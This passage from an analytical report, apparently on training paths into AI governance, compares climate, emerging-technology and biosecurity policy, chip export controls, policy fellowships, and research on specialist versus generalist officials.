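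### Where climate experience helps most

Climate work overlaps most with AI governance in drafting, building coalitions and assessing evidence. Practitioners get quick feedback on wording but wait much longer to learn whether a policy worked. Their contacts are in foreign ministries and UN bodies, which would help with a broad AI agreement but seldom lead to AI laboratories. Their knowledge of procedure stays useful because the IPCC has used line-by-line approval since 1990. How easily someone can enter the field now depends heavily on nationality. People who work on carbon markets keep the most career options because banks and energy companies also want their skills, while treaty specialists have fewer alternatives.

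| Target problem | Value of climate training | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Verified agreement between rivals | Moderate | It covers drafting and coalitions, but reviewers rarely look for deliberate cheating |
| B. Testing and auditing AI developers | Low to moderate | Carbon markets teach company reporting and audit, though nothing about AI models |
| C. Fast incidents | Low | Climate institutions work over years |
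| D. A technology nobody has named | Moderate, high if the harm is slow and has many sources | It shows how to turn early science into an international agreement |

The rating for problem A would rise if an agreement between two or three rivals grew to include many countries. Negotiators would then have to persuade governments with no advanced AI to accept inspections and reporting duties, and those governments would probably ask for money, technology or a vote in return. Climate negotiators have dealt with such demands since the early 1990s. Nuclear inspectors would know more about inspections, so a foreign ministry would do well to send both to the talks.

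The history of the climate convention is encouraging for problem D. The IPCC started work in 1988 and finished its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed the convention in 1992. Governments took four years to agree on the danger and have spent more than thirty trying to agree on who should do how much about it. Someone setting up the first scientific panel for a new technology could copy the early steps fairly closely, but would need a different model if the technology could cause a disaster before the panel finished its second assessment.

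## Emerging-technology policy and biosecurity

When a technology could cause a disaster before scientists agree on its dangers, officials have to write rules while the facts are unsettled. People in emerging-technology policy do this often, because their field covers whatever technologies are new. Civil aviation was once as new as AI is now, but it has since acquired its own regulators and specialists. The field's subjects therefore change every decade or two, though its policy tools change much less.

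Staff mainly use four tools. Export controls limit who abroad may buy a product, and research funding steers what scientists work on. Standards set out what a product must do to count as safe or compatible, and evaluation tests whether it does. One job can involve several of these tools or several technologies. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) describes a former fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee who covers export controls, global technology standards and foreign censorship. Another former fellow, on a Senate committee, covers AI, quantum computing, government purchasing and cybersecurity.

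### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022) quotes the government's aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

Officials first had to decide which chips counted as advanced. They scored a chip's processing power by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's later H200, for example, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia's redesigned chip for China kept its processing power but exchanged data more slowly,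 so it needed no licence. Writing such a limit takes someone who can read a chip's specifications and guess how an engineer would design around the limit.

The Bureau then had to learn from its critics. It had consulted its industry advisers before the 2022 rule but had not asked for public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) answers 43 sets of comments on 78 topics. One commenter said that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rule, and another said that the Bureau had not seemed ready to explain it. The Bureau rejected the first complaint but simplified the measurements anyway. It stopped using connection speed and added a limit on processing power relative to a chip's area, so that companies couldn't escape the rule by linking many smaller chips. It also extended the controls to more countries and to companies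 headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

Officials at this stage had to separate useful corrections from self-interest. Some commenters wanted more time before new rules took effect. The Bureau agreed that a delay would reduce confusion, but said that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. It settled on 30 days for most of the 2023 changes.

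Over the next two years, the government both added and reversed controls. In December 2024 the Bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. In January 2025 it tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers and issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. Companies were due to comply with most of the diffusion rule by 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a law firm's summary, but that month the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The government also blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit the 2023 limits, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In September it extended its restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and in November, during a trade truce with China, it suspended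 this extension for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025).

In January 2026 the administration decided to consider sales of H200-class chips to China, which it had previously refused by default. Staff had to turn that political decision into conditions they could enforce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps a company's shipments of a chip to China at half the number it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. People who draft these conditions are designing an audit, and they face the same problems of sampling and independence as nuclear inspectors and AI auditors.

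Remote use had become a large gap in chip export controls. A Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any, and the diffusion rule that might have prevented this was no longer in force. Rented computing supplied an estimated 24% of China's AI computing power, according to a think-tank report cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

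The Bureau closed most of the gap on 19 November 2026. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing power, or about 760 H200 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Enforcing it takes people who can trace company ownership and persuade foreign governments to help.

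CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Bureau again acted without first taking public comment, this time on a 132-page rule. The Bureau is taking comments until January 2027, so another round of corrections is likely.

An official who had specialized in one version of this policy would have had to start again several times. The Bureau cited American leadership in AI as a reason both for restricting chips in 2022 and for allowing more sales in January 2026. Knowing how to write a limit, check a customer or issue an urgent rule was useful under every version. Officials could also learn about timing from the reversals, since the government stopped enforcing the diffusion rule 18 months before it closed the gap on remote use.

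Officials learned within months that Nvidia had designed chips that the first export rule didn't cover. But they still can't easily tell how much the controls have slowed AI development in China, because nobody can observe the systems that Chinese companies would have built without them.

### Where policy fellows end up

Many technical people enter this field through a fellowship, which pays them to work in a government office or think tank for a fixed period. The Horizon Fellowship is for specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar subjects. Its notice, published by Binghamton University as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes a paid work test, about ten weeks of part-time training and a placement of six to 12 months, which some fellows can extend. Fellows need subject knowledge but no policy experience. Salaries for 2027 start at $78,000 for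 junior fellows and $130,000 for those with at least three years' experience or a doctorate.

TechCongress placed 15 fellows in congressional offices and committees in January 2026. The oldest fellowship programme, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), began with seven fellows in 1973. It had 281 in its 2024–25 class, according to AAAS's *Program History*, and mostly places scientists with doctorates in federal agencies.

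The programmes' reported results are very different. The AAAS figure comes from its *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources*. The civic technology figure comes from a researcher's study of 438 fellows, described in FEDmanager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*.

| Programme | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Horizon | Over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government work |
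| TechCongress | Over two-thirds stayed in the public sector, and 35 of 130 became congressional staff |
| AAAS | About half stay in policy, a quarter return to their old field and a quarter try something new |
| Three civic technology programmes | 17% still worked in government two jobs after the fellowship |

Much of the difference comes from what each programme counts. Horizon counts a think-tank job as policy work, but the civic technology study would not count it as government work. That study also looked two jobs ahead, by which time many people have moved on, and some fellows had no public record of where they worked, so its 17% may be too low.

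Selection makes the high figures hard to interpret. Suppose a programme accepts ten of its 20 finalists, and nine of those ten later work in policy, a rate of 90%. If six of the ten rejected finalists also went into policy, the fellowship may have made a difference for only about three people, and perhaps fewer if the interviewers were good at spotting the most determined applicants.

*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) made this kind of comparison for four American public service fellowships, none of them specifically about technology. It used the public career profiles of 2,141 fellows and finalists to compare how the two groups' employment changed after they applied. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap shrank over time but was still significant eight years after the programme began.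 Of the finalists who did not get a fellowship, 57% still worked in government at some point.

This is good evidence that a fellowship helps people get into government, although the selectors may have noticed differences between fellows and finalists that career records don't show. It isn't evidence that fellows do the work better, or that what they learn working on AI will help with the next technology. The only evidence on whether skills carry over is people's own accounts. In *From Bench to Bureaucracy*, a scientist who spent a fellowship year in Australia's health department describes having to learn new acronyms and a new writing style, but also finding research skills, such as combining evidence from many sources, useful in policy work.

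### Biosecurity, the oldest branch

Biologists have debated how to govern new technology for longer than AI researchers have. At a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, they agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different species. Governments and companies have since developed three kinds of work on preventing and surviving dangerous outbreaks.

**Oversight of dangerous research** means deciding whether an experiment is worth its risks before anyone knows the result. In 2011, one team in the Netherlands and another in the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Experts advising the US government first asked the journals to leave out key methods, then approved revised versions of both papers. The government stopped funding some experiments of this kind in 2014 and resumed in 2017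 with a review process. Officials who do this work learn to question specialists who know far more than they do and want the experiments approved. They get little feedback on their decisions, because no one can tell whether a project they stopped would have caused an accident.

**Screening of DNA orders** is closer to chip controls. Laboratories order custom DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. A careful company compares each order with the sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews it, checks who the customer is and asks why they need the DNA. Most large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009. They have to worry about customers who split an order among several companies, just as chip officials worry about customers who spread work across several data centres.

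Screening orders is hard to learn from because someone could do it for years and almost never see a real case. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of them from people with bad intentions. If screening flags nine of those ten and 1% of the rest, staff have about 1,009 orders to investigate, of which fewer than 1% are dangerous.

AI has made screening harder. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the DNA coding for them passed suppliers' screening software. As in coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity, the researchers first told the suppliers in confidence, and most had improved their software before the findings were published.

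**Pandemic preparedness** includes watching for outbreaks, stockpiling equipment, arranging vaccine contracts and rehearsing. Real pandemics are rare, so rehearsals provide some of the feedback that planners would otherwise lack. In 2019 the US health department ran an exercise, Crimson Contagion, that simulated a flu pandemic beginning in China. It showed that agencies were confused about who was in charge. The finding was correct, but the government didn't fix the problem before COVID-19 arrived months later.

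### Specialists in the COVID-19 pandemic

When COVID-19 arrived, governments turned to people who had prepared for something like it. Richard Hatchett and Carter Mecher, two doctors, had worked on the White House's pandemic flu plan in 2005 and 2006. With a colleague, they compared American cities in the 1918 flu and found that those that took several measures early, such as closing schools and banning gatherings, had peak death rates about half as high as those that did not. By 2020 Hatchett ran the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines. Within two weeks of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, it agreed to fund work by Moderna and others. Mecher was one of a group of doctors and officials who emailed one another from January 2020, urging an early response.

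Others gained influence later. Tom Inglesby, who had studied outbreaks at Johns Hopkins University since the 1990s, became a White House adviser on COVID-19. Beth Cameron led the National Security Council's pandemic office until 2017. The administration dissolved it as a separate office in 2018, and she returned in 2021 to rebuild it.

These people could act quickly because they already knew the methods and one another. Hill and colleagues found that researchers who moved into the subject from distant fields in 2020 had less success with their papers. But the well-known cases are those where a specialist was in the right place. Many people with similar training were never consulted, and the email group did not get the early measures it wanted.

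Long preparation can also focus attention on the wrong danger. Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planning concentrated on flu. In October 2019, an international index of health security ranked the United States first and Britain second, but both went on to have high death tolls. Preparation gave specialists access and helped them move quickly, but they still had to notice how the new disease differed from the one they had studied.

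The wait can also be long. If a pandemic on this scale happens once every 50 years on average, or with a probability of 2% a year, the chance of at least one is about 18% in the first ten years of a career and about 55% (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) over 40 years. Entering biosecurity solely to advise in the next great pandemic is therefore a considerable risk, though a smaller one for someone who would also find work on research oversight or DNA screening worthwhile.

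### Craft without depth

The main objection to emerging-technology policy as training is that it teaches people how to make policy without teaching them any subject properly. A congressional adviser who covers AI, quantum computing, purchasing and cybersecurity may know enough to brief a senator on each but too little to spot a serious mistake in any. As an example, 80,000 Hours cites the major opioid laws that skilful staff got through Congress in 2016 and 2018. The laws mainly concerned prescriptions, but by then illegally made fentanyl was driving the rise in deaths, which continued until 2022.

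Defenders of the field can reply that many people already have subject knowledge when they enter it. Horizon looks for people with demonstrated knowledge of a technology and then teaches them policy skills. 80,000 Hours argues that policy is often held back more by implementation, including drafting and bargaining between agencies, than by a shortage of good ideas. For a technology that has no experts yet, subject knowledge matters less and the habit of learning new subjects quickly matters more.

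The chip controls provide evidence for both sides. The 2022 rule failed because of a technical detail that a chip designer could have warned about, while the gap on remote use came from a political decision that technical knowledge alone would not have prevented. But the reply is weaker for a graduate who enters the field with no specialism, because they may never have time on the job to acquire one. Researchers have collected evidence on the larger question of whether generalists do worse than specialists in government.

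How long a person stays matters as much as how many subjects they cover. The Bureau took a year to correct the 2022 rule, so a fellow who arrived that autumn on a 12-month placement would have helped to write or explain the rule and left just as the correction came out. Someone who works on one policy tool, such as export controls or standards, for four or five years sees at least one policy fail and helps to replace it. They become a specialist in that tool instead of in a technology, and their expertise will probably last longer than knowledge of any one chip.

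### Jobs in 2025 and 2026

Entry routes into the US government have changed a lot. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, one of the four that Linos and colleagues studied. Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025) describes a semifinalist still waiting to hear whether she had a place. AAAS said the disruption affected its current fellows, its incoming class and its alumni. That year it started a separate fellowship that places scientists in think tanks, charities and companies.

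Horizon has grown instead, adding a senior level for people with about 12 years' experience and a faster programme that sends experienced people to work on AI in federal agencies. It has also attracted political criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* objected to its links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Horizon replied that its fellows hold a range of views and that their host offices direct their work. A programme's reputation may still help a fellow get some opportunities and hurt their chances of getting others.

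Biosecurity has fared worse in Washington. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous experiments on pathogens until a new policy was in place, and to revise the rules on DNA screening. In August the health department began cancelling nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines. The White House pandemic office, which Congress created in 2022, had almost no staff by mid-2025, and the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. Other countries are still hiring for this work. In May 2025 WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement, but left the terms for sharing pathogen samples and vaccines to later talks.

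European training programmes for outbreak investigators offer a route outside the United States. In a survey reported in *Field Epidemiology and Public Health Microbiology training*, 41% of the alumni who replied worked in national public health institutes and 10% at the World Health Organization. Only 38% of the network's members replied, and people who had left public health were probably less likely to reply. If no non-respondents worked in a national institute, the share would be about 16%.

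### Comparing the two as training

Emerging-technology policy does best on access, because its staff routinely meet AI companies, Congress and the security agencies. Its tasks overlap heavily with those of most AI governance jobs, many of which are already part of the field. How long the skills stay useful depends on whether a person learns the field's tools or only the current rules. People who get a good fellowship are paid better than in much of government, but there are few places, and most federal jobs require American citizenship.

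Biosecurity offers deeper subject knowledge than emerging-technology policy, and much of it lasts. Viruses evolve, but the ways diseases spread and laboratories fail change slowly. Outbreak investigators get feedback within weeks, while people who oversee research or prepare for pandemics may wait decades. Biosecurity jobs are currently hard to get in the United States, and technical work may require a doctorate, which takes years that could be spent learning about AI.

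| Target problem | Emerging-technology policy | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| A. Verified agreement between rivals | Moderate. It covers chips and customer checks, but restricting a rival is different from bargaining with one | Low. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspections |
| B. Testing and auditing AI developers | High for writing rules and standards, moderate for testing models | Moderate, but high for testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen |
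| C. Fast incidents | Low to moderate. Officials write urgent rules but seldom direct a response | High for pathogens, low for AI-enabled attacks |
| D. A technology nobody has named | High for people who bring or acquire a specialism, moderate for others | High if small laboratories could misuse the technology, otherwise moderate |

On problem D, biosecurity covers the case where nuclear training is least useful, a technology with no scarce material to count. A small laboratory can do dangerous biology with ordinary equipment and published methods, so biosecurity specialists have had to work through suppliers, funders, journals and scientists' own habits. They would know where to begin with a similar future technology. They would also know how incomplete such controls are, since screening DNA orders is still voluntary for many suppliers.

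A person can learn both a subject and the craft of policy. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* describes a graduate of a master's programme on biological threats who won a Horizon fellowship, starting at a security think tank before a post in the executive branch. He had already studied biological threats, and the fellowship gave him a way to practise policy work.

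## Specialists and generalists in government

Governments have long moved officials between unrelated jobs, and a few researchers have compared officials who move with those who stay. A specialist here is an official who has spent most of a career on one subject or in one office, while a generalist has worked on several subjects or in several offices. This research is the most relevant to the career question because it covers government officials, whereas the studies of transfer mostly covered schoolchildren, private employees and scientists, whose papers lost impact when they changed subject.

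### Who runs American programmes well

US presidents and their staff appoint people to between 3,000 and 4,000 government posts, and many of these appointees leave when the administration does. Career managers rise through the civil service. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, critics blamed the federal emergency agency's poor response partly on its many political appointees. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) examined whether appointees generally run programmes worse than career managers do. The title refers to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began merit-based hiring in the federal government.

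Lewis used scores that the White House budget office gave 614 federal programmes under President George W. Bush. Budget officials and the agencies together answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme, which produced a score from 0 to 100. The programme's results made up half of the score, and its purpose, planning and management made up the rest. Lewis then identified the heads of the bureaus (offices within a department) that ran the programmes and collected their biographies.

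Programmes run by career managers scored 69.6 on average, compared with 63.5 for those run by Senate-confirmed appointees and 58.7 for those run by other appointees. Appointees tended to run more expensive programmes, which may be harder to manage, so Lewis adjusted for programme type, budget and other factors. A gap of five to six points remained, enough to move a programme from the 90th percentile to the 95th.

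Lewis then looked for the reason. Of the career managers, 71% had worked in the bureau before they led it, compared with 25% of the Senate-confirmed appointees. Career managers had also been in charge longer, for an average of 38 months compared with 20. Appointees had slightly more education and had worked in more places. Managers with earlier experience in the same bureau scored about four to six points higher. Ten more months in charge added 2 to 2.5 points, although the benefit ended after seven to ten years.

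A follow-up supports only part of these results, which seem to favour staying in one place. *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012) used scores for 1,016 programmes, almost all that the government ran. Career managers again did better than appointees, by about five to seven points, and appointees who had worked for the president's campaign or party did worst. But having worked in the same bureau before no longer made a difference.

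| Manager's background | Change in score, 2007 study | Change in score, 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in the same bureau before | +4.4 | −0.6 (could be chance) |
| Worked in another federal department | +2.0 (could be chance) | +1.0 (could be chance) |
| Managed in the private sector | −1.0 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
| First year in charge of the bureau | about +2.6 | +0.7 |

Gallo and Lewis suggest that their yes-or-no measure of experience may have been too crude to distinguish a year in a junior post from a decade in senior ones. In the 2007 study, the effect of bureau experience was also smaller and less certain when Lewis compared managers within the same department. Time in charge had a benefit in both studies, though it was much smaller in the later one.

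The figures for work in another department come closest to measuring transfer in this research. Lewis found "no evidence that generalists are better managers on average", but the data don't rule out a benefit from experience elsewhere. The margin of error in the 2007 study runs from about −2 to +6 points, so outside experience could have helped as much as experience in the bureau, or not at all. Lewis adds that generalists may have received the hardest programmes, or may have moved often because they had failed elsewhere.

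Programmes whose managers had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14.5 points higher on the questions about purpose and design, probably because these managers knew how to state an aim that the president's staff would accept. The programmes' overall scores were no better, so knowing what politicians want does not seem to be enough to carry it out well.

The scores are open to doubt. In a survey of career executives who had taken part in the scoring, only about 18% thought the scores generally or almost always reflected real differences between programmes. Programmes in agencies with a conservative reputation also scored four to eight points higher than those in liberal ones, a gap as large as the one between career managers and appointees. When Gallo and Lewis repeated the analysis using only agencies where most of the surveyed executives thought the scores reflected real differences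 at least sometimes, career managers still did better.

Both studies cover people running existing programmes. When a government sets up an office for an unfamiliar technology, nobody has worked there before, so the first director can't have the advantage of earlier experience in the bureau. That director can still benefit from time in charge, which is a reason to stay for several years.

### Indian officers who did not choose their postings

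Americans who stay in one bureau and those who move may differ in ways that a biography doesn't reveal. The Indian Administrative Service, an elite corps that fills senior government posts across the country, offers a way round this problem because the government decides where its officers work. Officers enter through a highly selective process. Ferguson and Hasan (2013), in *Specialization and Career Dynamics*, studied their careers between 1974 and 2008. Eule (2013), in an account for Stanford's business school, reports that there were more than 4,000 officers and stresses that they could not choose how specialised their careers became.

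Officers with more specialised experience were more likely to be promoted at every career stage. Ferguson and Hasan then compared officers' skills with those their new jobs required. Early in their careers, specialised officers were promoted even to jobs outside their specialism, so their superiors seem to have taken specialisation as a sign of general ability. Ferguson told Eule that when somebody moves around a lot, "you can't tell if they're good at everything or bad at everything". Later in their careers, officers were promoted for the skills they had built up.

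The early result is encouraging for people who train in one field and expect to leave it. Several years in nuclear security might help someone get a job elsewhere by showing that they can master a subject, even one the new employer doesn't need. But the Indian officers all worked for one employer that could read their records, while recruiters in AI safety have reported trouble interpreting credentials from outside their field. Ferguson and Hasan hoped to look next at people who change both job and employer, as most people who move from arms control to AI would have to do.

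Promotion is also an imperfect measure of good work. Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2021), in *Organization of the State*, explain that officers rotate across so many tasks and departments that a single measure of their performance is extremely difficult to obtain. Politicians also have their own reasons for preferring one officer to another. Iyer and Mani's *Traveling Agents* examines how Indian politicians keep control of the bureaucracy by choosing which officials get which tasks. A specialised officer may therefore be promoted because superiors find them useful or easy to judge, without serving the public any better.

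The results also depend on what counts as one field. Ferguson notes in *ias_asq_replication*, a public copy of the data and code, that the researchers had to make judgment calls about how to classify officers' experience, and that these can affect the findings. Measures of task distance also depend on such judgment calls.

A service that rewards specialisation may not put specialists in charge of their subjects. ThePrint, an Indian news site, checked the 57 officers of the service who held the top rank of secretary when the government was advertising senior posts to outsiders. Only nine headed ministries directly related to what they had studied. The count leaves out what the officers had learned on the job, which probably matters more than a degree after thirty years' service.

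### Britain's gifted amateurs

The idea that a clever person can run any ministry was very influential in Britain. An official report of 1854 on the Indian service praised young men from Oxford and Cambridge who had studied nothing connected with their future careers. Another report that year proposed replacing patronage in the home civil service with competitive examinations. Over the following century, "all-rounders" who moved from subject to subject came to fill the top posts in the home service.

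The Fulton Committee's *The Civil Service* (1968) called the cult of the generalist "obsolete at all levels and in all parts of the Service". The committee complained that key officials rarely stayed in a job for more than two or three years, and often moved to a very different area. Scientists and engineers worked in separate hierarchies, while generalists kept control of policy and money. One member, Lord Simey, entered a reservation to the chapter that made these criticisms.

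The Fulton committee wanted officials to be good at their jobs and to know a subject deeply, but it did not want to replace generalists with narrow experts. It also criticised scientists for knowing too little about management, and it admired French engineers who were also skilled administrators. According to Hansard (1968), the record of parliamentary debates, the government accepted proposals to create a civil service college and to end the rigid division of staff into classes.

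Complaints about frequent moves continued after these reforms. In 2016 the minister Matt Hancock announced that "gone are the days of the gifted amateur" (Donaldson, *Specialists welcome*, 2016). *Moving on* (2019), by the think tank the Institute for Government, estimated that excessive turnover cost up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. It found that several departments lost a quarter of their staff each year. The Treasury's welfare team and the housing ministry's homelessness team had changed almost entirely in three years.

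The direct cost is small, at £74 million, or less than £200 for each civil servant. The institute argues that the indirect harm is greater, because new staff give worse advice and projects lose their leaders. This harm is plausible but much harder to measure.

The institute later corrected one of its most striking figures. It had written that senior civil servants stay in post for less than two years on average, but the data showed that those currently in post had been there for less than two years on average. If every official stayed exactly four years and moves were spread evenly, the average official at any moment would have been in post for two. In *First degree churn*, Sasse, the 2019 report's author, argues that staff now move even faster than in Fulton's day. The corrected figure does not establish that, because it is compatible with stays longer than the two or three years that Fulton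 described.

Turnover has varied a lot since then. The Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service* reports that 13.6% of civil servants left or moved to another department in 2021/22, the highest share in over a decade. The institute's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that the share was 12.7% in 2023/24 and fell to 8.9% the next year, which the institute suspects was because recruitment freezes left officials with fewer jobs to move to. These figures exclude moves within a department, because the government doesn't publish them, so an official who switched from farming to flooding in the same ministry would count as having stayed.

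The health department hired heavily for the pandemic, and in 2021/22 its turnover rose from 14% to 51% as about 1,300 staff moved to other parts of the civil service. The department lost much of its practical experience of COVID-19, and other departments gained people who had worked through an emergency. A study of how well they did in their new jobs would be a good test of whether their skills carried over.

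British officials also change jobs for reasons that have little to do with the value of broad experience. Many can get a pay rise only by moving. The government's digital staff can already earn more without changing roles, and the Foreign Office sets minimum terms for some posts, which may help explain its low turnover. Higher pay is therefore likely to draw someone who trains in the British civil service to a new subject every few years, and they may have to turn down money to develop deep expertise.

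The British figures show that officials move often and that the moves cost money, but none compare the work of specialists with that of generalists. The claim that policy suffers rests mainly on examples. Some evidence supports mixing the two groups. Lewis cites research on American state governments, in which the most accurate revenue forecasts came from agencies that combined political appointees and career officials, with one group in charge and the other on the staff.

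### Who has led the new AI bodies

Governments have only had to choose leaders for AI work since 2023, and their choices show which backgrounds they were willing to accept. The table covers 13 people: leaders of the UK AI Security Institute, early leaders of what is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the chair and lead writers of the two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. It summarises each career by the person's main earlier work and leaves out deputies and most of the US centre's leaders after early 2025.

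| Person | Post | Main earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, UK institute | Technology entrepreneur and investor |
| Oliver Ilott | First director, UK institute | Civil servant in the prime minister's office and on COVID-19 strategy |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, UK institute | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK institute | AI governance research, then governance work at OpenAI |
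| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, UK institute | AI research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director, US centre | Lawyer and White House economic policy adviser |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer, US centre | Engineer at the US standards agency, working on fingerprint quality and later AI risk |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, US centre | AI safety research at OpenAI and his own non-profit |
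| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, *International AI Safety Report* | AI research |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead, first edition | Machine learning research |
| Daniel Privitera | Lead writer, first edition | Founder of an AI policy centre in Berlin |
| Stephen Clare | Lead writer, second edition | Research on war between great powers, then AI governance |
| Carina Prunkl | Lead writer, second edition | Philosophy of physics, then the ethics of AI |

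Eleven of the 13 had already worked on AI in some way, including Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies. Only Ilott and Kelly had come up mainly through general policy work, and both became directors. Each worked alongside technical chiefs who knew the subject, as a well-connected official with outdated technical knowledge would need to. None of the 13 is known for a career in nuclear security, climate coordination or biosecurity.

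Several people came from other fields, but they took an AI job first. Clare studied the causes of great-power war before he worked on AI governance, and Prunkl moved from physics to the ethics of AI before she wrote about AI safety for governments. Tabassi is the clearest case of someone doing similar tasks in a new subject. She worked on measuring the quality of fingerprint images, which involves defining a test and getting other organisations to accept it, and then helped write her agency's guidance on AI risk. Anyone hoping to follow this route should probably look for the intermediate job early.

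The sample provides little evidence about a technology too new to have a name. AI research was decades old by 2023, so governments could hire people who had spent their careers on it. A newer technology might have few such people, and officials like Ilott or measurement specialists like Tabassi might make up a larger share of the leaders.

### The people who did not get the job

The table can show which routes have been open but not which work best, because it includes only people who succeeded. Suppose 400 AI researchers and ten arms-control officials wanted leading posts, and four of the researchers and one of the officials got them. The table would list four times as many researchers as officials, even though the officials' chance of success was 10% and the researchers' only 1%. Climate negotiators could be missing from the table because employers rejected them or because hardly any applied.

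The Indian study avoids much of this difficulty. In *To Succeed, Should You Specialize?* (Business and Management INK, 2013), Ferguson and Hasan explain that the structure of the service rules out self-selection and survivor bias, the error of judging a route only by those who completed it. The data include officers who never reached the top. Nobody has comparable records for people who tried to enter AI governance from other fields, and those who gave up after a few rejections are especially hard to find.

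Holding a post also does not show that someone did it well. Kelly and Ilott had to build new organisations within months, and their appointments are not evidence of whether an AI researcher would have built better ones. The fellowship study, which compared fellows with rejected finalists, is a better model for research on this question. The two institutes presumably know who applied for their jobs, what those people had done before and how they performed on trial tasks. Anonymous counts of this information by earlier field would be more useful to someone choosing where to train than more examples of successful careers.

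## The risk of overvaluing one field

Without records of how applicants from different fields fared, people often judge a field by its history. A field that has already dealt with one danger looks like good preparation for the next. Nuclear security attracts this reasoning most, and Hatz finds that nuclear models appear dominant in AI governance, particularly in proposals about catastrophic risks. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

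1. The field has handled a technology with comparable stakes.
2. The new problem shares the features that made the field's methods work.
3. The skill of the field's people, more than circumstance, explains its success.
4. The field's people are therefore the best prepared for the new problem.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If each independently has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.7³, or about 34%. Training in the field may still be useful if a premise is false, but the argument no longer shows that it is the best choice.

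### Comparable stakes

Few later technologies are likely to have higher stakes than nuclear weapons, but the size of the stakes doesn't show what kind of work would prevent a failure. An engineered virus and a nuclear war could both kill millions of people, yet laboratory inspectors and missile negotiators do very different jobs. A plane crash rarely kills more than a few hundred people, but some of what aviation regulators do may be closer to auditing an AI company than anything in arms control is.

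Because the stakes are high, nuclear officials get used to handling secrets, briefing heads of government and planning for disasters that will probably never happen. These habits would help with another dangerous technology, but intelligence officers and pandemic planners develop them too.

### Arms controls for hacking tools

A method can fail when a new problem lacks the features that made it work, as governments discovered when they applied arms export controls to hacking tools. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, and each state requires its companies to get a licence to export anything on the lists. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists found that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to governments that spied on dissidents. Britain and France then persuaded the group to add "intrusion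 software" to its lists in 2013 (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa 2019) explains that policymakers were thinking about "cyber weapons", which led them to think about export controls for weapons.

The definition covered software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections to take data or run outside instructions. The drafters tried to be careful by controlling only the systems for producing, operating or delivering intrusion software and the technology for developing it, not the software itself. A company that sold a spyware kit to a foreign police force would therefore need a licence.

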